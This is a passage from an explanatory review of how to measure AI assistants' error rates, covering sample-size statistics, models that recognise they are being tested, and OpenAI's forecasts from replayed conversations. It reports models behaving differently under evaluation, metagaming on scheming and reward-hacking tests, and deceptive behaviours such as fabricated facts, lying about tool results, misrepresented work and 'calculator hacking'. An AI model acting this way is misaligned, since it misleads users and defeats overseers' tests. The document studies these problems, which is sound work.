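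*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* measures the size of errors directly, using a 2016 statistics competition in which each team wrote one program to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 simulated datasets. The organisers knew the true effects. The experimenters gave OpenAI's Codex 5.2 the same instructions 20 times and ran the resulting programs.

Three of the 20 programs did not run, and five of the others made extreme errors. The experimenters measured errors in standard deviations of the outcome, a scale on which 0.8 is a large effect. Two programs had typical errors of more than 100 billion. Eight programs did about as well as the middle of the original field, and all eight used an existing software package for the difficult part of the analysis. Many of the others wrote a different method from scratch and got it wrong.

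The share of usable programs, 8 of 20 attempts by this standard, summarizes these results better than the average or median error. The average error of the 17 programs that ran is about 19 billion standard deviations, nearly all of it from two programs. The median doesn't reflect the extreme errors, because it falls among the 12 programs without them, even if the three that did not run are counted as the worst. The experimenters left those three failures out of their error figures. Leaving them out here would raise the usable share from 40% to 47% (8 of 17).

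Smaller errors may have been more dangerous than the largest ones, because any statistician would notice an effect of a billion standard deviations. Nearly all the programs, including the eight better ones, produced 95% uncertainty ranges that contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. The ranges therefore overstated how certain the estimates were, and nothing in the output would have warned the user.

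The experimenters conclude that Codex 5.2 was less accurate and far less consistent than the human experts. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, since each team could discard its early attempts before submitting, while all 20 of the model's attempts counted. The sample is also small, so three failures in 20 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. OpenAI has since replaced the model, so the result is mainly useful as an example of how to measure variation.

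### How many replies a low error rate needs

An assistant can make no errors in a test and still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* replies without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate after *n* error-free replies is roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 error-free replies, for example, the error rate could still be 0.3%.

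Estimating a low rate precisely takes many more replies. The standard error of a measured rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For it to be a tenth of the rate itself, the tester needs

*n* = 100 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

For an error rate of 0.3%, this is about 33,000 replies, which would contain about 100 errors. The 95% confidence interval would still be roughly 0.24% to 0.36%.

| Error rate | Error-free replies needed to put the upper limit here | Replies needed for a 10% relative standard error |
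|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 900 |
| 1% | 300 | 9,900 |
| 0.3% | 1,000 | 33,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |

Comparing two models takes no fewer replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 0.3% and 0.2%, a tester needs about 39,000 replies from each model. All these figures apply only if the grader is perfect. At such low error rates, an imperfect grader's false alarms can outnumber the real errors.

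They also assume that each reply answers a different question. Rerunning the same questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it adds less information. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every rerun gives the same result and so adds no information. A tester who still counts the reruns as independent can make any difference between two models look statistically significant by running enough of them.

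Zhou and colleagues measured how much repetition helped on their programming problems. On average, a model passed or failed a problem on all five runs 80% of the time. Treating the runs as independent understates the variance of the score by a factor of

1 + (*R* − 1) × ρ

where *R* is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same problem. The median ρ was 0.744, so with five runs the factor is about 4 and the true margin of error is twice as wide. If factual errors were equally consistent, 33,000 replies to 6,600 questions would be worth only about 8,300 replies to separate questions. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the margin by only 14% for the median model. With correct margins, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate.

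These wider margins are for predicting how a model will do on new problems. If only the 99 problems in the test mattered, the margin that treats all runs as independent would be about twice as wide as it should be, because the difficulty of those problems would no longer add uncertainty. Most users will ask questions that are not in the test, so testers should normally spend extra money on new questions. Two or three runs of each question are enough to estimate how consistent the model is.

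## Models that recognise a test

A test can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that people who know they are being watched tend to try harder, take more care and act in more socially acceptable ways. In medicine this is often called the Hawthorne effect. For example, if a nurse visits trial patients every week to count their tablets, they might take 90% of their doses instead of 70%. The trial's results would then come from patients who take the drug more reliably than they would in ordinary care. Pragmatic trials therefore keep follow-up close to usual care.

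A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it can tell that it is being tested, or reasons as if it were. The text it receives can reveal the test, for instance by looking like an exam question. Recording the conversation does not in itself affect the model's reply, because the model receives the same text whether or not a grader will read that reply.

### Three measures

The first measure uses a detector, a model that reads a finished conversation and classifies it as a test or real use. This shows whether the conversation contains enough clues to tell the two apart, but not whether the original model noticed them, since nobody asked that model whether it was being tested.

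The second measure uses another model, called a monitor, to search the tested model's chain of thought for statements that the conversation is a test. This measure more closely reflects what happened while the tested model was answering, but it misses any recognition that the model did not write down.

The third measure is how often the model reasons about how someone will judge or supervise it, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*. This is broader than recognising a test. A model that works out what a grader probably wants is metagaming even if it never considers whether the conversation is a test or is wrong about the grader. OpenAI tracked both kinds of reasoning through part of o3's training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, mentions of being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples. These mentions stayed at zero on capability tests,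 but metagaming rose on both types of test.

### GPT-5.2 in tests and in real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied all three measures to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They compared real ChatGPT conversations, replayed ones (in which the model writes a new reply to an earlier user's message) and six groups of traditional tests. They also used GPT-5.2 as the detector, in separate conversations.

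| Conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming (covert misconduct) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward hacking (cheating on tasks) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
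| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The detector identified nearly every test, public or private. Its reasoning mostly mentioned obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

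The monitor looked for mentions of an alignment test. AIME is a mathematics competition, so GPT-5.2 could have recognised it as a test and still have a zero in the middle column. The 26.80% for scheming depends heavily on how many samples came from each set of tests. About 6,000 of the 10,000 samples came from a single set of sabotage tests, where the rate was 43.68%. The rate was zero in eight of the other 14 sets.

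The very low rates for real use probably include false alarms, because the grader is imperfect. When OpenAI had people check the flagged replies in another sample of ChatGPT traffic, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of replies. That sample may have come from a different model, so this figure does not correct the 0.12%.

Tests can be less conspicuous than this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated the work of a research assistant inside an AI company. The models they tested were close to chance at telling these simulations from real use.

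Some models detect tests only by their format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how well 37 open-weight models could detect tests, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.714 on a set of chat transcripts, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research. They then used prompts in which benchmark-style wording was equally common in tests and real use. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it classified almost everything in benchmark style as a test.

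When interpreting a score, it may not matter whether the model recognises the test or only its format. If exam-style questions make the model more careful, its score will be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary conversation. A student who pastes in an exam-style homework question will also get the more careful answer.

### Recognition that the reasoning does not mention

A model that mentions being tested less often than its predecessor may still recognise more tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite the UK AI Security Institute's results for two versions of Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%. But when the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%.

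Donnelly and colleagues also measured how often Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, commented in its reasoning that a prompt looked like a test question. It did so on 43.0% of prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on 34.5% from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The rate was 7.5% on real conversations from WildChat.

To study cases where a model recognises a test without saying so, the researchers trained a copy of the model to add a section sign (§) to its reply whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. The copy added the sign to 99.9% of its TruthfulQA replies, but to only 0.5% when the system prompt said that the conversation was not an evaluation. The original model may recognise TruthfulQA less often, because the copy's training used benchmark prompts as examples of tests. The researchers then used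 the copy to check three methods of detecting recognition from a model's internal activity, and none predicted the sign reliably.

Two other studies found a difference between a model's internal activity and its words. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026) could partly separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six open models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to prompts from an honesty test showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which replies did show one. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) translated internal activity into text. They found more signs of unspoken awareness in tests than in real traffic, and fewer once they made the inputs more realistic. They had no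 independent record of what the model had recognised, so they could not verify individual cases.

### From recognising a test to acting on it

Recognition distorts a score only if the model then behaves differently. Leaving aside differences between the questions themselves, the effect on an error rate is

gap = (share of tests recognised − share of real conversations mistaken for tests) × (error rate when the model does not see a test − error rate when it does)

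Suppose a model errs in 4% of replies when it takes a conversation for a test and in 6% otherwise. If it takes 99% of test conversations and 5% of real ones for tests, its measured error rate will be about 1.9 points (0.94 × 2) lower than its error rate in real use. If it erred equally often whether or not it took a conversation for a test, there would be no gap, however well it recognised tests. For replayed conversations, the two recognition rates are so close (5.12% and 5.38%) that the gap would be less than a hundredth of a point. The 99% is probably too high for a model that hasn't been asked whether it is being tested, so 1.9 points is closer to an upper limit.

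Most research on models that recognise a test concerns misconduct and harmful requests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed internal features related to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that recognising tests had improved its results. However, a model that is less able to notice suspicious content might also behave worse in real use, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of recognising a test.

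Williams and colleagues had a monitor rate how much metagaming influenced GPT-5.2's decisions, from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 on the scheming tests and 72.7 on the reward-hacking tests, compared with 0.08 in real use. OpenAI found that metagaming accompanied both good and bad conduct in o3, and that in one test it increased during training while the rate of misconduct ended about where it started.

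Telling a model that it is in a test gives mixed results. Nayan and colleagues put harmful requests to 35 open models, which complied with 18.0% of them on average. When the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, compliance fell to 13.2%. When it said that the situation was real, compliance was lower still, at 12.2%. The models may have been responding to any hint that the request was serious, since behaving better only in tests would not explain the drop when the situation was called real.

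Telling models that they are being tested can also shift their behaviour in opposite directions. In *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, Jonnalagadda (2026) took prompts from alignment tests and added a note saying that this was an evaluation. Qwen3's refusal rate rose by 5.4 points and Claude Opus 4.7's fell by 6.7 points, while four other models showed no clear change. The note therefore shifted the difference between Qwen3's and Opus's rates by about 12 points. Testers who compare models cannot rely on such effects to cancel out, whereas in a clinical trial extra attention often affects both groups alike and leaves the difference between them roughly intact.

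However, Knecht and colleagues (2026), cited by Donnelly and colleagues, saw at most small changes in the answers when they added statements about being tested to open models' reasoning, or removed them. Even so, Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### What is known about factual accuracy

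There is far less evidence on whether recognising a test makes a model's statements more or less accurate. Several of these studies use truthfulness tests only as a source of prompts. For example, Heidari and colleagues took prompts from TruthfulQA and the honesty test MASK, but their grader scored only what the models said about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests, which would suggest a smaller effect on accuracy.

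Another part of Jonnalagadda's study, a draft by a single researcher, comes closest to a direct test. Across eight models, a note saying that this was an evaluation made no overall difference to accuracy on capability tasks. An average can hide opposite changes in individual models, as the refusal results show. The questions also came from benchmarks with or without the note, so the models may have recognised a test in both conditions. The result shows that the note has little overall effect, but not that the same models would be equally accurate with ordinary users.

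If recognising a test affects an answer only when the model reasons about grading or oversight, OpenAI's figures imply a rough upper limit of 1.46% of answers changed on AIME and 0.84% on OpenAI-Proof QA. The monitor's average ratings for influence were also very low, at 0.25 and 0.53 out of 100. The limits do not hold if recognition also changes answers without appearing in the model's reasoning. Both tests are question-answering tests, and neither measures how often a model makes false statements in conversation.

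The Macquarie triage study offers indirect evidence. Rewriting its exam-style cases in a patient's voice changed accuracy only slightly, raising it for one answer format and lowering it for the other. If exam-style wording made models much more accurate, the rewriting should have lowered accuracy in both formats. But the researchers did not check whether the models still recognised the rewritten cases as tests.

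Recognising a test could plausibly make a model more or less truthful than it is with users. A model that recognises a TruthfulQA item as a trick question may avoid a misconception that it would repeat to a user who mentioned the subject in passing, so its score would overstate its truthfulness in use. On a test like SimpleQA, a model that responds as if only correct answers counted may guess where it would have told a user it was uncertain, so its error rate would be higher than in use.

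A tester could investigate this by asking the same factual questions with and without a statement that the conversation is not an evaluation, then grading the replies for false claims and abstentions. In Donnelly and colleagues' specially trained model, such a statement almost eliminated the sign for a test. In other models, the tester would first have to show that the statement affects whether the model recognises a test. A third version with an unrelated sentence of the same length would show whether any change came from the statement's meaning or from the longer prompt.

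## Forecasting error rates by replaying real conversations

Benchmark questions differ from the ones people ask, and models can often tell when they are being tested. Evaluators can largely avoid both problems by reusing real conversations. In a *deployment simulation*, a company has an unreleased model write new replies in earlier conversations with a released assistant, then uses those replies to forecast how often the new model will go wrong, before anyone has relied on it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as a complement to existing safety tests.

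### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues randomly sample user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply. The new model then writes its own reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT. Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 whether a visa allows part-time work, then asked which form to fill in. If the sample includes the second question, GPT-5.4 answers it after reading GPT-5.2's answer to the first. Any mistakes the old model made earlier in the conversation are therefore still in the text the new model reads.

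Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on OpenAI's list. The researchers add any that matter and finalize the grader's instructions for every category. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labels the new replies, and the share it flags in each category is the forecast. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model. The researchers can then check whether the audit missed anything, whether each rate moved in the direction they expected, and how close the forecasts were.

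They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4. They left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the API and the coding tool Codex. The forecasts therefore don't cover a law firm on an Enterprise plan, or a tenant who uploads a lease and asks what it means.

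GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search, a new behaviour that OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*. In hindsight, an audit of simulated replies would have found this before release. This was the audit's only success, and it is little evidence of how well the audit detects rarer problems, because calculator hacking was the most common form of misaligned behaviour in any of the releases. The audit found nothing new in real conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers calculated that it would probably have found any new type of misaligned behaviour that occurred in at least 3 of every 100,000 replies, assuming that it never overlooks a type with ten or more examples in the sample.

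### Did the forecasts get the direction right?

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The other assumed that every rate would match the previous model's.

The difficult prompts cover only nine categories of disallowed content, such as hate and self-harm. In these categories, 13 rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts could not predict any change. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, both little better than chance.

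The figure of 12 out of 13 therefore doesn't measure truthfulness. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes across all 20 categories, which include several forms of deception.

### Forecasts against an assumption of no change

Williams and colleagues also compared forecast and actual rates for all 20 categories in three releases and found a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. Assuming that nothing would change between releases would also give a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every release. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the actual rates is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

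The main test of the forecasts used a scoring rule. A forecast rate *p*, for a category whose actual rate turns out to be *r*, gets the score

−[*r* × ln *p* + (1 − *r*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

and lower scores are better. The researchers scored the simulation and the no-change assumption in each category and averaged the differences. They then asked how often the simulation would do at least this well if each category were equally likely to favour either method. The answer was 66% of the time (*p* = 0.66), so the test gives no reason to think that the simulation was better overall.

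The researchers preregistered this test, meaning they filed their forecasts and analysis method before they saw the results. They later made several changes, and Williams and colleagues report the outcome at each stage.

| Stage | *p*, simulation against no change | *p*, simulation against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts filed on 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts from an improved simulation, filed on 20 April, before anyone on the team had seen the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
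| After corrections, made once the team had seen the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team made the April forecasts without seeing the outcome, but after GPT-5.4's release and with a simulation it had improved in the meantime. One later correction fixed a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 268. The error made the no-change assumption look much worse than it was, and correcting the figure accounts for the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.66.

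A single number could matter this much because the scoring rule gives most weight to common categories. It penalizes a twofold error about 100 times as heavily in a category that is 100 times as common. If fabricated facts were excluded from the scoring, the simulation would have beaten the no-change assumption. If lying about tools were excluded instead, the simulation would have been about two and a half times as far behind. The test result therefore depends largely on these two categories, both about truthfulness.

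The other correction fixed a mistake in the estimates from the difficult prompts and made those estimates more accurate. The simulation still did better (*p* = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this result is not confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcome. The difficult prompts were also at a disadvantage because the researchers converted scores on them into rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of only three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on the prompts, and the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the actual rate was 11.4.

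The simulation did better than the no-change assumption when rates changed a lot. Its forecast was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where GPT-5.4's rate differed from its predecessor's by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a company deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change, and a no-change forecast is bound to do badly in categories selected because they changed.

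### Truthfulness in GPT-5.4

Seven of the 20 categories concern truthfulness. The table gives flagged replies per 100,000, with OpenAI's definitions in shortened form.

| Category | Meaning | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | States as true something that the model's own reasoning indicates is not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244 | 339 | 247 |
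| Misrepresented work | Claims to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Lying about tools | Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Calculator hacking | Uses the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Real-world experiences | Claims first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts | 49 | 15 | 35 |
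| Background work | Claims to be working in the background when it is not | 16 | 12 | 8 |

The forecast was most clearly successful for lying about tools. The rate of such lies more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the actual rate.

Compared with GPT-5.2's measured rate, the forecast implied that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by half, but it rose by a fifth. For concealed uncertainty, the forecast implied an increase of about 40%, but the rate barely changed. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast. In all three categories, the no-change assumption would have been more accurate.

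The actual rate of fabricated facts was two and a half times the forecast, a gap that chance cannot explain. The forecast corresponds to roughly 250 flagged replies and the actual rate to more than 2,200, so the 95% margins of error are about 12% of the forecast and 4% of the actual rate.

The errors partly cancel out across categories. The seven forecasts add up to 975 flags per 100,000 replies and the actual rates to 1,113, so the forecast total was 12% too low. Assuming no change would have made it 18% too low. One reply can receive several flags, so these totals are not the share of replies that were flagged.

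The category of fabricated facts covers only cases where the model's reasoning contradicts its reply, so none of these figures is the rate at which GPT-5.4 made false statements. If the model gives the wrong notice period for a tenancy and nothing in its reasoning suggests doubt, the reply does not count. Such errors are probably far more common than fabricated facts. In August 2025, OpenAI's fact-checking grader found a major error in 4.8% of GPT-5 thinking's replies to representative prompts, about 15 times the rate of fabricated facts in GPT-5.4. The models and graders differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

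OpenAI notes that the method could forecast any property of a model's replies, which would include ordinary factual errors. But to count those errors, the grader would have to find out what is true, whereas here it mostly compares a reply with the model's own reasoning and tool use.

The "actual" rates also come from a grader. Because the same grader labels the replies before and after release, a good forecast shows only that the grader flagged about the same share both times, and the flags could still be wrong. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5.6 report that the grader for fabricated facts has lower precision, so more of its flags are false alarms. If half of the 322 flags were false alarms, the real rate would be 161, but a forecast of 322 would still have looked perfect.

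### An unfaithful environment and changed conversations

A forecast can miss because the simulated environment differs from the product, for example in how web search works. It can also miss because people ask the new model different things than they asked the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after GPT-5.4's release by having GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations as well as in GPT-5.2's. In its own conversations, any difference between the simulated and actual rates must come from the environment or from chance. The extra simulation does the same job as the third group of patients in the radiotherapy example:

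forecast ÷ actual rate = (rate in old conversations ÷ rate in new conversations) × (rate in new conversations ÷ actual rate)

Both rates on the right-hand side, apart from the actual rate, come from simulations. Suppose the actual rate is 100 per 100,000. GPT-5.4 has a simulated rate of 50 in its own conversations and 60 in GPT-5.2's. The forecast is then 60% of the actual rate:

60 ÷ 100 = (60 ÷ 50) × (50 ÷ 100)

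0.6 = 1.2 × 0.5

The environment halves the rate, and the older conversations raise it by a fifth. These effects partly cancel out, so the forecast is more accurate than it would be with the environment's effect alone.

For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this. Engineers can improve the environment, so these errors are easier to reduce than errors caused by changes in what users ask, which nobody can know in advance.

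A company can measure the environment's effect before release by simulating the old model in the old model's own conversations. If the simulation misses in the same way for both models, the company can correct for it:

corrected forecast = old model's actual rate × (new model's simulated rate ÷ old model's simulated rate)

For harassment, for example, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 and its actual rate was 56.0, so the simulation underestimated the rate by about a third. The uncorrected forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, and the actual rate was 63.4. The corrected forecast would have been 56.0 × (36.5 ÷ 37.6), or 54.4, much closer to the actual rate.

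The correction reduced the average error for GPT-5.4 from a factor of 1.5 to 1.4 across the nine categories of disallowed content with published figures. Assuming no change gave a factor of 1.6. The correction made the forecasts worse for some categories, including sexual content, and nine categories are too few to show that it helps in general. OpenAI has since moved towards this approach. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted changes by comparing simulations of the new model and of GPT-5.5 in the same conversations.

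### Drift within a release

Rates also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In the typical category, the rate varied more within a single release than between releases. In the quarter of categories with the biggest changes, the rate changed more between releases than within one.

Some of the variation within a release may come from OpenAI's updates to system prompts and other settings during those weeks. Users' questions also change, for instance with school terms or the news. Whatever the cause, a model's error rate in use is not fixed. If a new model's rate is 20% higher than its predecessor's, that difference may be no larger than the one between two months with the same model.

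The drift suggests that forecasters should use the most recent conversations they have. The GPT-5.4 forecasts relied on conversations from 11 December to 31 January, while the researchers measured the actual rates from 12 to 26 March, so even the newest conversations were about six weeks old. Williams and colleagues chose an older and wider sample because it covers more seasons and topics, but they now think recent data might have worked better.

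### Simulated tools

Tools are the hardest part of an environment to reproduce. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times in one task, and the files and websites will have changed by the time of the simulation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would be dangerous because it could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The simulator could see what happened in the original task, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, and look up tool responses from other conversations. It also had read-only access to network services. To test realism, a judge model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It picked the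 simulated one in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of this help and in 49.5% when it had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%.

The 49.5% figure may be close to the best case, because the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other. In later tests with newer models, the figure was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. The close match between simulated and real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 therefore does not fully extend to coding tasks with a newer model.

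Companies can also use simulations without forecasting rates. Nubank, a digital bank, uses them to test its customer-service agents before customers see them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes and exposed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Because the tools returned invented data in the right format, such a simulation can show that an agent fails to request an account balance, but not how often customers would receive a wrong balance. Nubank still bases its release decisions on results with real customers.

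### Public conversations as a substitute

OpenAI automatically removes account details and other identifying information from the conversations it uses, and publishes only totals. This protects users but prevents outsiders from repeating the study. The company chooses the conversations, writes the grader's instructions, runs the simulation and measures the outcome. Preregistration limits how much it can adjust the forecasts afterwards, and the copying error is public because the researchers reported it.

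Outsiders can run their own simulations with public conversations. WildChat contains a million of them, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies in 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the error rates in those replies with the actual rates in ChatGPT. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

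*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models, adding o3 and GPT-5. The WildChat conversations it used were two to three years old. About two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1's replies to them showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the one in ChatGPT. Across all categories and models, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. An estimate of 10 per 100,000 could therefore mean an actual rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000, which is precise enough to tell common problems from rare ones but not to choose between two similar assistants.

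The results were much weaker for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with the work of agents: fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, misrepresented work, lying about tools, calculator hacking and background work. The reported errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme misses may explain that figure, because the average error across all eight categories of misalignment was only a factor of 3.6. The six categories include every truthfulness category in the GPT-5.4 table except claims of real-world experiences. Public conversations are therefore least reliable as a substitute when used to forecast truthfulness.

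Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning, which the grader needs in order to tell whether the model contradicted itself. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but for concealed uncertainty it roughly tripled. Without the reasoning, the grader cannot distinguish a reply that hides a doubt from one written without any doubt.

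Anyone can use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four developers, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for finding serious misconduct, their ranking nearly matched Petri's, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may have favoured models from its own company. Repeating the test with o3 as the judge gave nearly the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Each reply received a single overall verdict, so the ranking does not show which model is the most truthful.

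### What a single reply leaves out

A simulation stops after one new reply, so it leaves out the user's response, which is useful evidence about errors. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had models review real ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. The assistant confidently described a different earthquake and repeated its answer despite several objections. In another, the assistant wrote a spreadsheet program that deleted whole rows, and the problem became clear only when the user reported losing all the data.

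In a simulation, the grader would see only the first reply about the earthquake. It could check the sources, but it would not have the user's objections as a clue or see the assistant repeat the mistake. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts, but they were forecasting how often their graders flag single replies. Longer simulations might still help with errors that build up over a conversation, though they would need a model to play the user and could not show whether real people believe a false reply.

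Simulations can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. With hundreds of millions of messages a day, a failure at that rate would still happen thousands of times. Oversampling risky conversations and then reweighting the results would help with known risks, but it would not reveal failures that depend on a new feature, because no earlier conversation could have used it.

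### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

OpenAI's later reports add only limited evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI published forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol would, among other changes, conceal uncertainty 10% less often and misrepresent its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. It counted a change as significant if one that large had less than a 10% chance of arising by luck, and it didn't adjust for the number of categories tested. It reported four significant changes. If it tested about 20 categories, about two would be expected by luck alone.

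The same report measures the environment's effect by simulating GPT-5.5 in its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Much of the error for disallowed content could have been due to chance, but several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large for that. The forecasts for truthfulness therefore still relied on the less faithful simulation.

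OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it never checked them against the outcome. It had since changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison impossible, and it promised to prioritize such checks in future. A company that changes its forecasting method with every release cannot build up a record of how accurate its forecasts are. It could improve the method and still build that record by keeping the old simulation and grader running until it has checked the forecasts they produced.

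Coding tasks inside OpenAI provide some informal support. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and the company saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff. For GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks and found 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra report's sections on disallowed content, hallucinations and alignment give no forecast for ChatGPT, and OpenAI cautions that the coding results do not directly measure safety for outside users.

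## Designing a more pragmatic evaluation of truthfulness

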